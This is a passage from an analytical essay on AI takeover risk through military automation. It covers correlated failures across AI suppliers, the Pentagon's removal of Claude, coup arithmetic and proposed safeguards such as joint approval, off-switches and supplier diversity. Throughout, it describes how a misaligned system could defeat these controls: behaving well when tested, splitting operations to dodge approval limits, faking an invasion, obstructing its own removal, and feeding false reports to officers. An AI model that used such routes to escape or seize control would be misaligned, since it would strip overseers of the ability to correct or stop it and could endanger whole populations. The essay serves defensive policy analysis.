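| Three models, 40 per cent common cause | 0.11 | 0.023 | 0.02 |

Using three suppliers instead of one makes total failure 400 times less likely if failures are independent, but only two and a half times less likely with the common cause. Adding more suppliers would barely help, because the common cause would affect their models too. The army would gain more from a supplier that trained its models differently.

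Using three suppliers also more than doubles the chance that at least one model is hostile. An army that mainly feared spying or sabotage would therefore have a reason to use only one supplier.

The calculation assumes that hostile models would cooperate, which they may not. Training three models with the same method might give them different hostile goals, and each could then have reason to expose the others. The 0.02 is the chance that all three models are hostile, so the chance that they are all hostile and work together must be lower.

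### How similar different companies' models are

Nobody has measured how much of the risk of a hostile goal is common to all models. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, which is easier to do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

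Random choice is too low a baseline, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Some of the official answers are probably mistaken, as they usually are in large question sets, and on those questions the best models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. These objections weaken the result but probably don't explain all of the agreement.

The same paper includes a test that more closely resembles a set of safeguards. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by every company. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent were. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but 20 rankings from language models were clearly worth much less than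 20 independent rankings.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasts from each of three models made by different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error to roughly (1 + 2r)/3 of a single forecaster's. Averaging therefore removes about 53 per cent of the squared error for people with a correlation of 0.2, but about 15 per cent for these models. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The comparison is also rough, because the human figures come from separate research.

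Both papers measured shared errors in models that are now old, and an error such as a wrong answer on a biology quiz doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal. Still, some likely causes of the similarity could affect goals as well. Companies train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, and a method that rewards one company's model for appearing honest may also reward a rival's model for it. If hostile goals were as strongly correlated as the forecasting errors, the chance that all three models in the calculation were hostile would be nearly 0.04, not much lower than the chance for a single model. There is no good reason to expect that exact figure, but there is also no evidence that hostile goals would arise independently in each model.

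### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon found out how much it relied on one AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before then, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that national security agencies used the company's Claude models extensively for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the military used OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models only on unclassified systems.

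Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Amodei refused to give way, arguing that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening both to label Claude a security risk and to force Anthropic to supply it because it was essential to national security. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts.

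The military found Claude difficult to replace. An official had already conceded to Axios that replacing it quickly would be hard, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Pentagon users, who would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections and revalidate systems, estimated that the replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the order to remove Claude allowed exemptions for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative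 exists". Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users stalled and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over.

The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors also had to find out where Claude was being used. Software companies build on one another's products, so an application's users may not know that it relies on Claude.

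The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters including Vincent that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and that it had moved Maven months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

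People disagree about how well the replacement went. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said it had no operational impact. Palantir makes Maven, so it has an interest in saying this. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote later that month that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. However, the reports they cite for the Pentagon's struggle to remove Claude date from March.

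The courts have not settled the dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August a federal judge struck down one designation, according to Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it.

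The removal took about seven months, even though the reason for it was public and Amodei had offered to help with a smooth handover. A hidden goal would be harder to discover, and a misaligned model might obstruct its own removal, for example by omitting some of the software that relied on it from an inventory. But the Pentagon was replacing a model it found useful and kept using during a war, and it wanted to do so without stopping work. If officials had believed the model was hostile, they would presumably have switched it off within days and accepted the disruption. However, the more work depended on the model, the stronger the evidence they would probably want before switching it off.

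Michael told Vincent that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He wanted several mainly because the best model changes from month to month. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, so the choice depended on the mission. Using several models makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but it is a limited safeguard against misalignment. If ChatGPT does one job and Grok another, each job still relies on one model. To use one model to check another, the army would have to give both the same job and have somebody investigate when their outputs differ.

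### One well-tested model or several

A military has good reasons to use a single model. Testers with the right security clearances are scarce, and they could study one model for a year instead of three models for four months each. Soldiers would get to know its weaknesses. Engineers could fix a fault once and send the fix to every copy. With three suppliers, the military would need three sets of tests and patches, and foreign spies would have three companies to target.

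The case for choosing one model and testing it thoroughly is stronger when the suppliers' models are more similar. In the common-cause calculation, three models with a 40 per cent common cause have a 0.02 chance of all failing. A single model would do as well if deeper testing cut its own chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.02, which seems achievable. If the three models' failures were independent, testing would have to cut that chance to 0.000125, which does not seem achievable.

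But this assumes that extra testing finds hostile goals as readily as it finds bugs. More tests will usually expose more bugs, but a capable misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and another eight months of testing might not change that. Engineers also can't patch a goal they haven't found. A single update can also spread a new fault to every copy at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Armies can guard against a faulty update by trying it on a few units first, but a misaligned model that was willing to wait would behave well during the trial.

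Using several models also lets officers compare their recommendations. If one model recommends moving fuel away from the units guarding the capital and two others don't, an officer has a reason to investigate. The studies of correlated errors suggest that such comparisons will catch fewer unintentional mistakes than people might hope. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it shared some of their wrong answers. It is unknown whether models would share a hostile goal as readily as they share errors.

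It therefore seems sensible to use one well-tested model for routine work, such as summarising maintenance manuals, and models from different companies where a hostile one could do irreversible harm. This includes monitoring and any system that can send orders to weapons. Forethought goes further and recommends that governments buy all military AI from multiple providers. It also warns that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, in which case models from several suppliers might still share one fault.

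The fourth premise is most convincing when armed forces have installed one model on many networks and let it direct machines there. Air gaps and fragmentation don't keep that model from the weapons, and a second supplier helps only if its model lacks whatever made the first one hostile. The premise is much weaker for a system that starts outside those networks and has to break into each one. Claude was inside the Pentagon's classified networks, but the work Amodei described was mostly analysis and planning. A hostile model in that position would still have needed people, or machines controlled by other systems, to act on what it wrote.

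## How much automation analysts consider dangerous

A hostile model needs people or machines to act on its output, so the danger it poses depends on how much its army has automated. But "degree of automation" can refer to at least six things:

- *Share* is how much of a force's fighting strength comes from machines without crews.
- *Autonomy* is how much each weapon does by itself once someone has switched it on.
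- *Human steps* are the human bottlenecks left between a decision and its effect.
- *Concentration* is how much of the force answers to one controller or one AI model.
- *Speed* is how fast the force acts compared with how fast people can intervene.
- *Reversibility* is how quickly people could take the work back.

A force can score high on one measure of automation and low on the rest. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that found 49 weapon systems already in service that could attack targets without a human operator. Dozens of navies have used automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles for years. Those guns are highly autonomous, but nobody could use them to take over a country.

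### Share of the force, and the few-battalions claim

Forethought worries most about military AI that is widely deployed and autonomous enough to replace soldiers completely. But it doesn't think a coup would require automating the whole military, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

The evidence for this is a footnote citing Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). It gives three examples: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so these groups were even smaller than the claim suggests.

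The circumstances of these coups make them weaker precedents for AI takeover. French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days. (This was in 1964, although the footnote gives 1963.) Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup in Ghana, had ruled the country two years earlier and was popular with ordinary soldiers.

Forethought suggests that other troops might stay out of a coup for reasons including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, popular support for the coup, inertia, and confusion that lasts until it is too late to intervene. Confusion, inertia and intimidation could help an AI system as much as a general, but popular support could help it only if it hid behind a human leader.

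A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of a country's fighting strength that the system controls, and *r* the fraction of the remaining strength that actively resists. If all parts of the force fight equally well, the system is stronger than its opponents when

s > r(1 − s), or equivalently s > r / (1 + r).

In Tom Davidson's example of a plotter who wins with a tenth of the military's AI systems, none of the rest resist (*r* is zero), so almost any share would be enough. If 5 per cent of the rest resist, the system needs just under 5 per cent of the total. If half of them resist it needs a third, and if all of them do it needs half. Davidson accepts the last case, agreeing in his AXRP interview that a third of an army cannot stage a coup against two thirds that know they are united.

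People might never accept an AI system as their government, so *r* would probably rise as they found out what had happened. The few-battalions claim therefore applies fairly well to the first hours of an AI takeover but poorly to the months that follow.

Davidson gives one reason why an AI system might keep power longer than a junta. Military rulers in Ghana once handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with them, and a country works badly when everyone else stops cooperating. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who stop cooperating. Replacing them would take far more automation than an army needs for a coup, and most of it would be civilian.

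### Speed

Paul Scharre is more concerned with speed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he uses Chinese scholars' term "battlefield singularity" for a tipping point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. Warships already have an automatic mode for air defence because several missiles may arrive before a person can respond. Scharre imagines this small area of machine combat growing until it covers a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side. Commanders would be able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time.

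He compares this with stock markets, where trading programs have caused sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can impose a similar pause in a war. He fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it.

Suppose two drone swarms exchange attacks every five seconds, and each loses 5 per cent of its remaining drones in every exchange. If a commander has full authority to stop the battle at any time but needs two minutes to notice the fighting and order a halt, 24 exchanges will take place first, and each side will lose about 71 per cent of its drones (1 − 0.95^24).

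Scharre says this might take several decades. Armies would have to learn how to use swarms as well as buy them, and he notes that the cavalry had little enthusiasm for tanks. Given recent AI progress, several decades seems rather long to me, at least for armies at war, which quickly learn what works.

Speed is a better measure of the danger of escalation than of takeover. A very fast war could kill many people without giving any AI system lasting power, while a slow takeover could succeed if people trusted the system throughout. Speed would help a misaligned system mostly when it acted openly, because people would have less time to disconnect it.

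### The case for empowered military AI

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College also expect war to become too fast for people, but they want the United States to go further with automation. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), they argue that the country should lead in developing "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently. They give three reasons for doubting that people will stay at the centre of military decisions.

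The first reason Hill and Gerras give is biological. People tire, forget and get emotional, and they have never met anything more intelligent than the cleverest human. Hill and Gerras expect advanced AI to be so much more intelligent than people that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot would look negligible by comparison.

Their second reason is that keeping a human in the loop will not work in a fast war. Hill and Gerras compare the officers who approve AI recommendations to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who can't keep up with wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt and stuffs them into her hat. Officers who fall behind might approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings without permission so that fewer recommendations need their approval. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said that the targeting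 system Lavender always had another 36,000 targets waiting. Another user said he spent 20 seconds on each. At that rate, one person would need 200 hours without a break to review 36,000 targets.

The third reason is that America's likely adversaries will build such systems anyway. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and fear falling behind the United States. Authoritarian governments also fear that their own soldiers might turn against them, and machines would let them rely less on soldiers.

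The second reason is the most convincing. It should worry people who fear AI takeover as much as it worries Hill and Gerras, because when officers stop checking, the human steps remain in the procedure but no longer act as a safeguard.

The third reason partly works against their conclusion. A government that buys robots because soldiers might refuse its orders is removing the people who could refuse orders from a misaligned system. This may be a good reason to expect Russia or China to automate, but they would be taking a serious risk that the United States need not take.

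Hill and Gerras would require such AI systems to prove themselves against the best human experts in realistic simulations before they are deployed. But a misaligned system that was very good at war would pass easily, because the simulations would test its skill and would not reveal what it would do once it commanded an army. Hill and Gerras also want new forms of arms control, though they expect these to manage the technology rather than prevent it, and they argue that a country without such weapons would have no influence in the negotiations.

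### Control as a matter of degree

Chin and colleagues start from what people need in order to be in control. They must be able to set and change their goals, and to cope with obstacles. The parts of their organisation must have roughly the same goals as the whole. People also need a working *control loop*, a process of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, which repeats until the goal is achieved.

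An army can use AI at each stage of its operations, from sensing to acting, as the US military has begun to do with Maven. Commanders could lose control even if only the sensing is automated, because good officers with obedient troops will still fail if their information about the battlefield is wrong.

In this account, people can lose some control to AI that is far less capable than superintelligence, and this has long been possible. They can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a ministry might lose track of its fuel deliveries while its government could still decide whether to go to war. This approach is useful for detecting small losses of control, but it does not identify a point at which they add up to a takeover.

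*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) quantifies control over military AI agents, which interpret orders and make their own plans. It uses six measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it tracks | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the officer meant | 0.7 |
| Correction | How much of the intended change a correction produces | 0.6 |
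| Belief | How closely the agent's confidence in key judgements matches the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | How much remains of the agent's budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed what the agent was doing | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | What fraction of a swarm responds and behaves consistently | 0.7 |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of its six component scores. Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2, they may take no autonomous action.

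Sahoo illustrates this with eight drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three become confident that an important target is nearby. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the supposed target, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets the beliefs the drone formed from the false data. The score returns to normal 22 minutes after the attack began.

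The example shows how an agent could accept a correction and largely ignore it, which a simple check for a human in the loop would miss. The cut-offs are not quite consistent, though. Since the overall score is the lowest measure, it falls below 0.6 once a drone has used more than 40 per cent of its irreversibility budget. The drone must then stop taking irreversible actions, so it would normally never reach the point where only 30 per cent of the budget is left, which triggers the irreversibility alert. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated by experiment, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the drones useless.

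The score is less helpful against a misaligned system that is patient. Sahoo proposes testing agents with small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands, but a system waiting for a better opportunity would obey both. The score also describes a single mission. A force of eight drones and one of 80,000 could both score 0.92, although losing control of the larger force would be far more dangerous.

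### How many drones a catastrophe would take

Maas and colleagues think autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that drones built to kill individuals could cost as little as $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Killing a million would take two million drones and $400 million, roughly the price of eight American Minuteman III missiles with their warheads. These estimates are unsettled, however. Another researcher, Alexey Turchin, suggests that drones would have to cost less than $1 each for fleets of this size to become practical.

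The chapter puts more weight on supply. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of military attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. Tiny drones would be easier to make in huge numbers, but they can't carry much or fly far. An attacker would also have to get the swarm to its targets, and states that want to kill on this scale already have nuclear weapons.

The supply argument no longer holds, at least for small drones, because Ukraine produced nearly two million drones in 2024, although most were much simpler than the aircraft in the 2019 forecast and needed pilots. Maas and colleagues had already expected that a state preparing to fight an equal could increase production quickly. Delivery is still a serious obstacle.

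A million deaths is the wrong test for takeover, since a few thousand drones might be enough to seize a capital. Mass internal repression, which the chapter mentions as a case that needs more research, is closer to what a system would need to hold a country.

### Is there a numerical threshold?

None of these analysts says what percentage of a military would have to be automated for an AI takeover to become possible. Davidson's figure of one tenth is an illustration, and it depends on everyone else doing nothing. Sahoo's cut-offs are for restricting agents during a mission, and the figure of a million deaths in Maas and colleagues' chapter measures the size of a disaster. Forethought comes closest to setting a threshold when it recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, but it does not say how many that is.

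Analysts may be right not to give a number. In the simple model, the dangerous share of automation ranged from almost nothing to half, depending on how many people resisted.

### Three invented forces

Three imaginary armies show how much the choice of measure matters.

The first, the *drone army*, gets 90 per cent of its fighting strength from autonomous drones. A hundred officers each command a separate group of drones. The officer must launch the group, which then chooses targets within an area the officer has set. The groups run different models, and the army has dismissed most of its pilots.

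The second, the *robot guard*, is a small force of robots in a mostly human army. The robots provide 5 per cent of the army's fighting strength, and a single AI model plans and carries out everything they do.

The third, the *advised army*, has no autonomous weapons. Its commanders all consult the same AI adviser and nearly always do what it recommends. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) asks whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that should fail according to all their training. These commanders would, because the adviser has been right so often.

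The table ranks the three from 1 (most dangerous) to 3 (least).

| Measure | Drone army | Robot guard | Advised army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy of each weapon | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lack of human steps | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Concentration | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of taking the work back | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each force ranks first on at least one measure. The drone army looks the most alarming, and its automation would be the hardest to reverse, since training a new generation of pilots could take a year or more. But a misaligned system that captured one group of drones would gain less than 1 per cent of the army's strength, and would have to capture each of the other groups separately.

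A robot guard with 5 per cent of the army's strength would obey a hostile model at once, because no soldiers would have to be persuaded. The model might hold the presidential palace for a few hours, but it would be outmatched as soon as slightly more than 5 per cent of the other troops resisted.

The advised army comes last on four of the six measures, and a hostile adviser could not fire a shot, but it would reach every commander at once. Forethought describes a human-led coup in which most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser because it is the best available, and the plotters hack it to tell everyone at the same moment that the coup already has the army's support. A misaligned adviser would not need to be hacked, though it would probably need a human figurehead to make its story believable.

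The most dangerous arrangement may be a combination of the last two. Suppose 20 per cent of the human troops would normally resist the robot guard. The robots would then need about 17 per cent of the army's total strength to win, but they have only 5 per cent. If the officers also relied on a hostile adviser whose false reports cut resistance to 4 per cent of the human troops, the robots would need just under 4 per cent of total strength, so their 5 per cent would be enough. A defence ministry that bought the robots and the adviser through separate programmes could judge each of them safe and miss the danger of combining them.

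## Proposed limits and whether they would stop a misaligned system

A defence ministry could also limit how anyone uses the robots and the adviser it buys. Forethought's report on coups proposes five limits for autonomous weapons:

- Many officers share command, each controlling a small group of weapons.
- Several people must approve any large operation.
- The weapons may not fire on the country's own citizens.
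- Several independent suppliers provide them.
- People can shut them down with a hard-coded switch that doesn't depend on the AI model.

Forethought designed these limits to stop human plotters. A general planning a coup may be unable to change how his robots respond to an illegal order, so a rule in their software could stop him. If that software is itself a misaligned model, the rule restrains it only if something outside the model enforces the rule, such as a person or a separate circuit.

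### Dividing command among officers

One proposed limit would cap how many autonomous weapons each officer can control, so a general could command a large force of them only through junior officers. If each officer controls 50 drones, a plotter who wants 10,000 has to win over 200 people. That is far fewer than the soldiers in an ordinary force of similar strength, but any of the 200 could refuse or warn somebody.

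Dividing command among 200 officers achieves very little if one misaligned model runs all the weapons, because the officers all give their orders to copies of the same model, which can ignore every officer at once. Dividing command is more useful if the weapons work properly and a hostile system is forging orders from headquarters. That system would have to deceive 200 officers instead of one, though this might not be hard if they all relied on the same adviser.

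The main military drawbacks are the number of people required and the need to coordinate them. The 200 officers have to talk to one another, perhaps over radios that the enemy is jamming, and an army that is short of people may not be able to spare so many.

The Pentagon is centralising at least part of its drone force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for the new command, two months after Hegseth proposed it. A central command can oversee drones without giving every order itself, so centralisation is compatible with dividing control, but it could make the division easier to abandon in a war.

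### Approval by several people

Forethought proposes joint approval as an alternative to dividing command. A large group of weapons could act as one force, but only after several people had approved its orders. Bigger changes to the force's objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

An approval requirement would obstruct a human plotter who couldn't choose the approvers. A president who could dismiss them might appoint others, as China's leaders replaced the general who refused to march on Beijing in 1989, though judges are usually harder to replace.

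A misaligned model that controls the weapons can ignore a rule requiring human approval unless a physical barrier enforces it. An army could, for example, keep drones in launch racks that open only when enough officers enter their keys. The model would then need the officers' approval and might try to get it with a false report.

A misaligned system could also divide a large operation into small ones. Suppose that launching more than 500 drones takes five signatures and launching fewer takes one. The system could launch 10,000 drones as 25 operations of 400, each needing only one signature. A cap on the total number of unlocked drones would prevent this.

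Joint approval takes time. The delay matters little for an offensive that commanders have planned for days, but a warship under missile attack can't wait for five people to approve its response. Militaries would therefore exempt defensive weapons, some of which could also be used to attack.

Hill and Gerras object that overloaded officers will approve recommendations in bundles. They are probably right about individual targets, but the objection is weaker for large operations, because five people could spend an afternoon examining one offensive a week.

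### No use against citizens

Under one proposed limit, fully autonomous weapons could fight abroad, but at home they could attack only foreign invaders or other AI systems. If citizens rebelled, the human army would have to respond without these weapons. Forethought calls this limit "more speculative" than training weapons to obey the law.

A coup usually needs force in the plotter's own capital, so the ban would deny him the weapons where he needs them most. He might get around it by describing protesters as foreign invaders. Forethought acknowledges that the ban could have dangerous edge cases and wants many independent teams to search for them before deployment.

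If a ban on firing inside the country's borders exists only in the model's training, a misaligned model may not follow it. A separate circuit could instead block the weapon from firing there. But a simple circuit can't distinguish an invader from a citizen, so either the model has to make that distinction or a person has to unlock the weapons during an invasion. A misaligned system would then have a reason to fake an invasion. The circuit would also need the weapon's location, and enemies can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals.

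How much military capability a country would lose depends on where it expects to fight. The United States mostly fights overseas and would lose little. Ukraine is fighting largely on its own territory, so a strict ban would make most of its autonomous drones useless until somebody unlocked them.

The best argument for the ban may be that it forces a country to keep enough human soldiers to handle a rebellion. Those soldiers could also fight the machines, even if the circuits failed.

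### Several suppliers

Forethought proposes having enough weapons suppliers that none could stage a coup by tampering with its own products. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers to design and pilot the weapons, since otherwise one developer could subvert all the weapons.

Using weapons from several suppliers is a good defence against a company executive who gives his products a secret loyalty. It does nothing against a president whom every supplier's weapons obey. Against misaligned models, it works only to the extent that the models' faults are independent, as the earlier common-cause calculation showed.

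Buying from several suppliers may also raise the price. Suppose the cost of building a drone falls by 15 per cent each time a factory doubles its total output. Three factories that each build a third of the drones would spend about 29 per cent more per drone than one factory that built them all. The army would also need three sets of spare parts. But competition could lower prices, since a single supplier that knows the army can't replace it has little reason to charge less.

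### The off-switch

Forethought's last limit is a remote shutoff switch under human control, which should be hard-coded so that it works even if the AI hasn't learned to obey. For example, a separate receiver could cut power to the weapon's motors regardless of what the model is trying to do. Of the five limits, this seems the best suited to stopping a misaligned system. It would stop a human plotter only if someone else controlled the switch.

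Jamming is the main difficulty. If a weapon runs until it receives a signal to stop, anyone who jams that signal keeps the weapon running. The alternative is a weapon that stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the renewals.

Jamming that blocks the renewal of permissions is a bigger problem for weapons that operate longer. A small attack drone flies for less than an hour, so it could receive a one-hour permission at launch and keep operating if jammed, though nobody could then recall it. A ground robot like the one that guarded a Ukrainian road junction for 45 days would need many renewals. If each permission lasted a day, jamming that lasted longer than that would stop the robot unless a soldier reached it and renewed the permission by cable.

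Whoever controls the switch can also disarm the army. This would suit an enemy, and it would suit a misaligned system that wanted to disable the forces opposing it. Suppose three officers each hold a key. In a real emergency, each has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable and willing to use it, and an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each one. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

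| Keys needed | Switch fails in a real emergency | Intruder can disarm the army |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 14% |
| Any two | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 66% | 0.01% |

With these invented figures, requiring two keys looks like a sensible compromise, but the extra keys would not help if one false report persuaded all three officers that nothing was wrong.

Someone also has to notice the danger in time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. In an automated army, those resources might include repair robots that could remove the off switches, which is a good reason to keep human staff in the repair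 workshops.

An extra receiver would probably add little to the price of a $100,000 munition, but it could noticeably raise the price of a drone that costs less than $1,000. Forethought would apply similar safeguards to general-purpose robots that somebody could quickly turn into a military force, so civilian manufacturers might also have to pay for safeguards.

### Insisting that rivals keep human control

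A country that adopted all five limits might still face rivals that had adopted none. In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tentatively suggested that countries might do best to insist that their *adversaries* keep human control over military systems.

The argument for limits starts with the pressure to automate. Military leaders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI will conclude that the AI should replace them, and leaders who refuse may look irresponsible. People could gradually lose control this way without anyone deciding to give it up. A country can prefer an enemy's human officers, even if it distrusts them, to machines that pursue military objectives without compassion. Petrov's doubts in 1983, for example, protected Americans as well as Soviet citizens.

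The possibility of AI takeover strengthens this reasoning, because a misaligned system that captured one country's automated army could threaten every other country. Each country therefore has an interest in its rivals' soldiers being able to refuse orders.

However, each country would also like an exception for itself. Suppose removing people gives a country a military advantage that gains it 3 points and loses its rival 3, but adds a takeover risk that loses both countries 2. A country that automates alone gains 1 point, while its rival loses 5. If both automate, the advantages cancel out but the risks add up, so each loses 4. Each country is better off automating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did.

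An agreement could solve this if each side could check that the other was complying. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes managed this. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No similar measurement shows whether a person controls a drone. The same drone might need a pilot during the inspection and fly itself the next day after a software update.

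Biological weapons are perhaps a closer precedent. The 1972 convention that bans them still has no formal verification system, partly because many governments and companies do biological research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify.

They suggest research into tamper-resistant equipment that would monitor the computing power each country uses for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. Inspectors might find physical limits easier to check, since they could see whether a launch rack stayed locked without its keys. But a country that let a rival examine its locks and off-switches would also help that rival attack them.

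Critics of arms control argue that transparency exposes weaknesses. Some add that agreements can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, and others say that agreements can't change the interests that divide countries. Fujimoto and Benz accept that their faith in arms control may be mistaken. If its drawbacks are too great for now, they suggest that countries proceed cautiously with AI and keep talking to each other.

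### The rules in force

Current rules require much less. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires a review of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. This comes close to an off-switch, but none of the requirements the Association lists would make the switch work without the AI model. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. That same week, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate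 use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, which makes any rule about them easier to avoid.

No binding international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most countries had at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol. At about two in the morning on the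 last day, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three Russia had got both removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wording that survived supports this account. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention governing the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block a binding rule in 2028.

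## Whether military automation matters if civilian routes to power exist

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover warehouse robots, rented servers or bank accounts. If a misaligned system could take over with those alone, it would not need an army, and keeping people in the armed forces would do little to stop it. The argument's fifth premise is that civilian routes to power are not that easy.

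### Necessary, sufficient and helpful means

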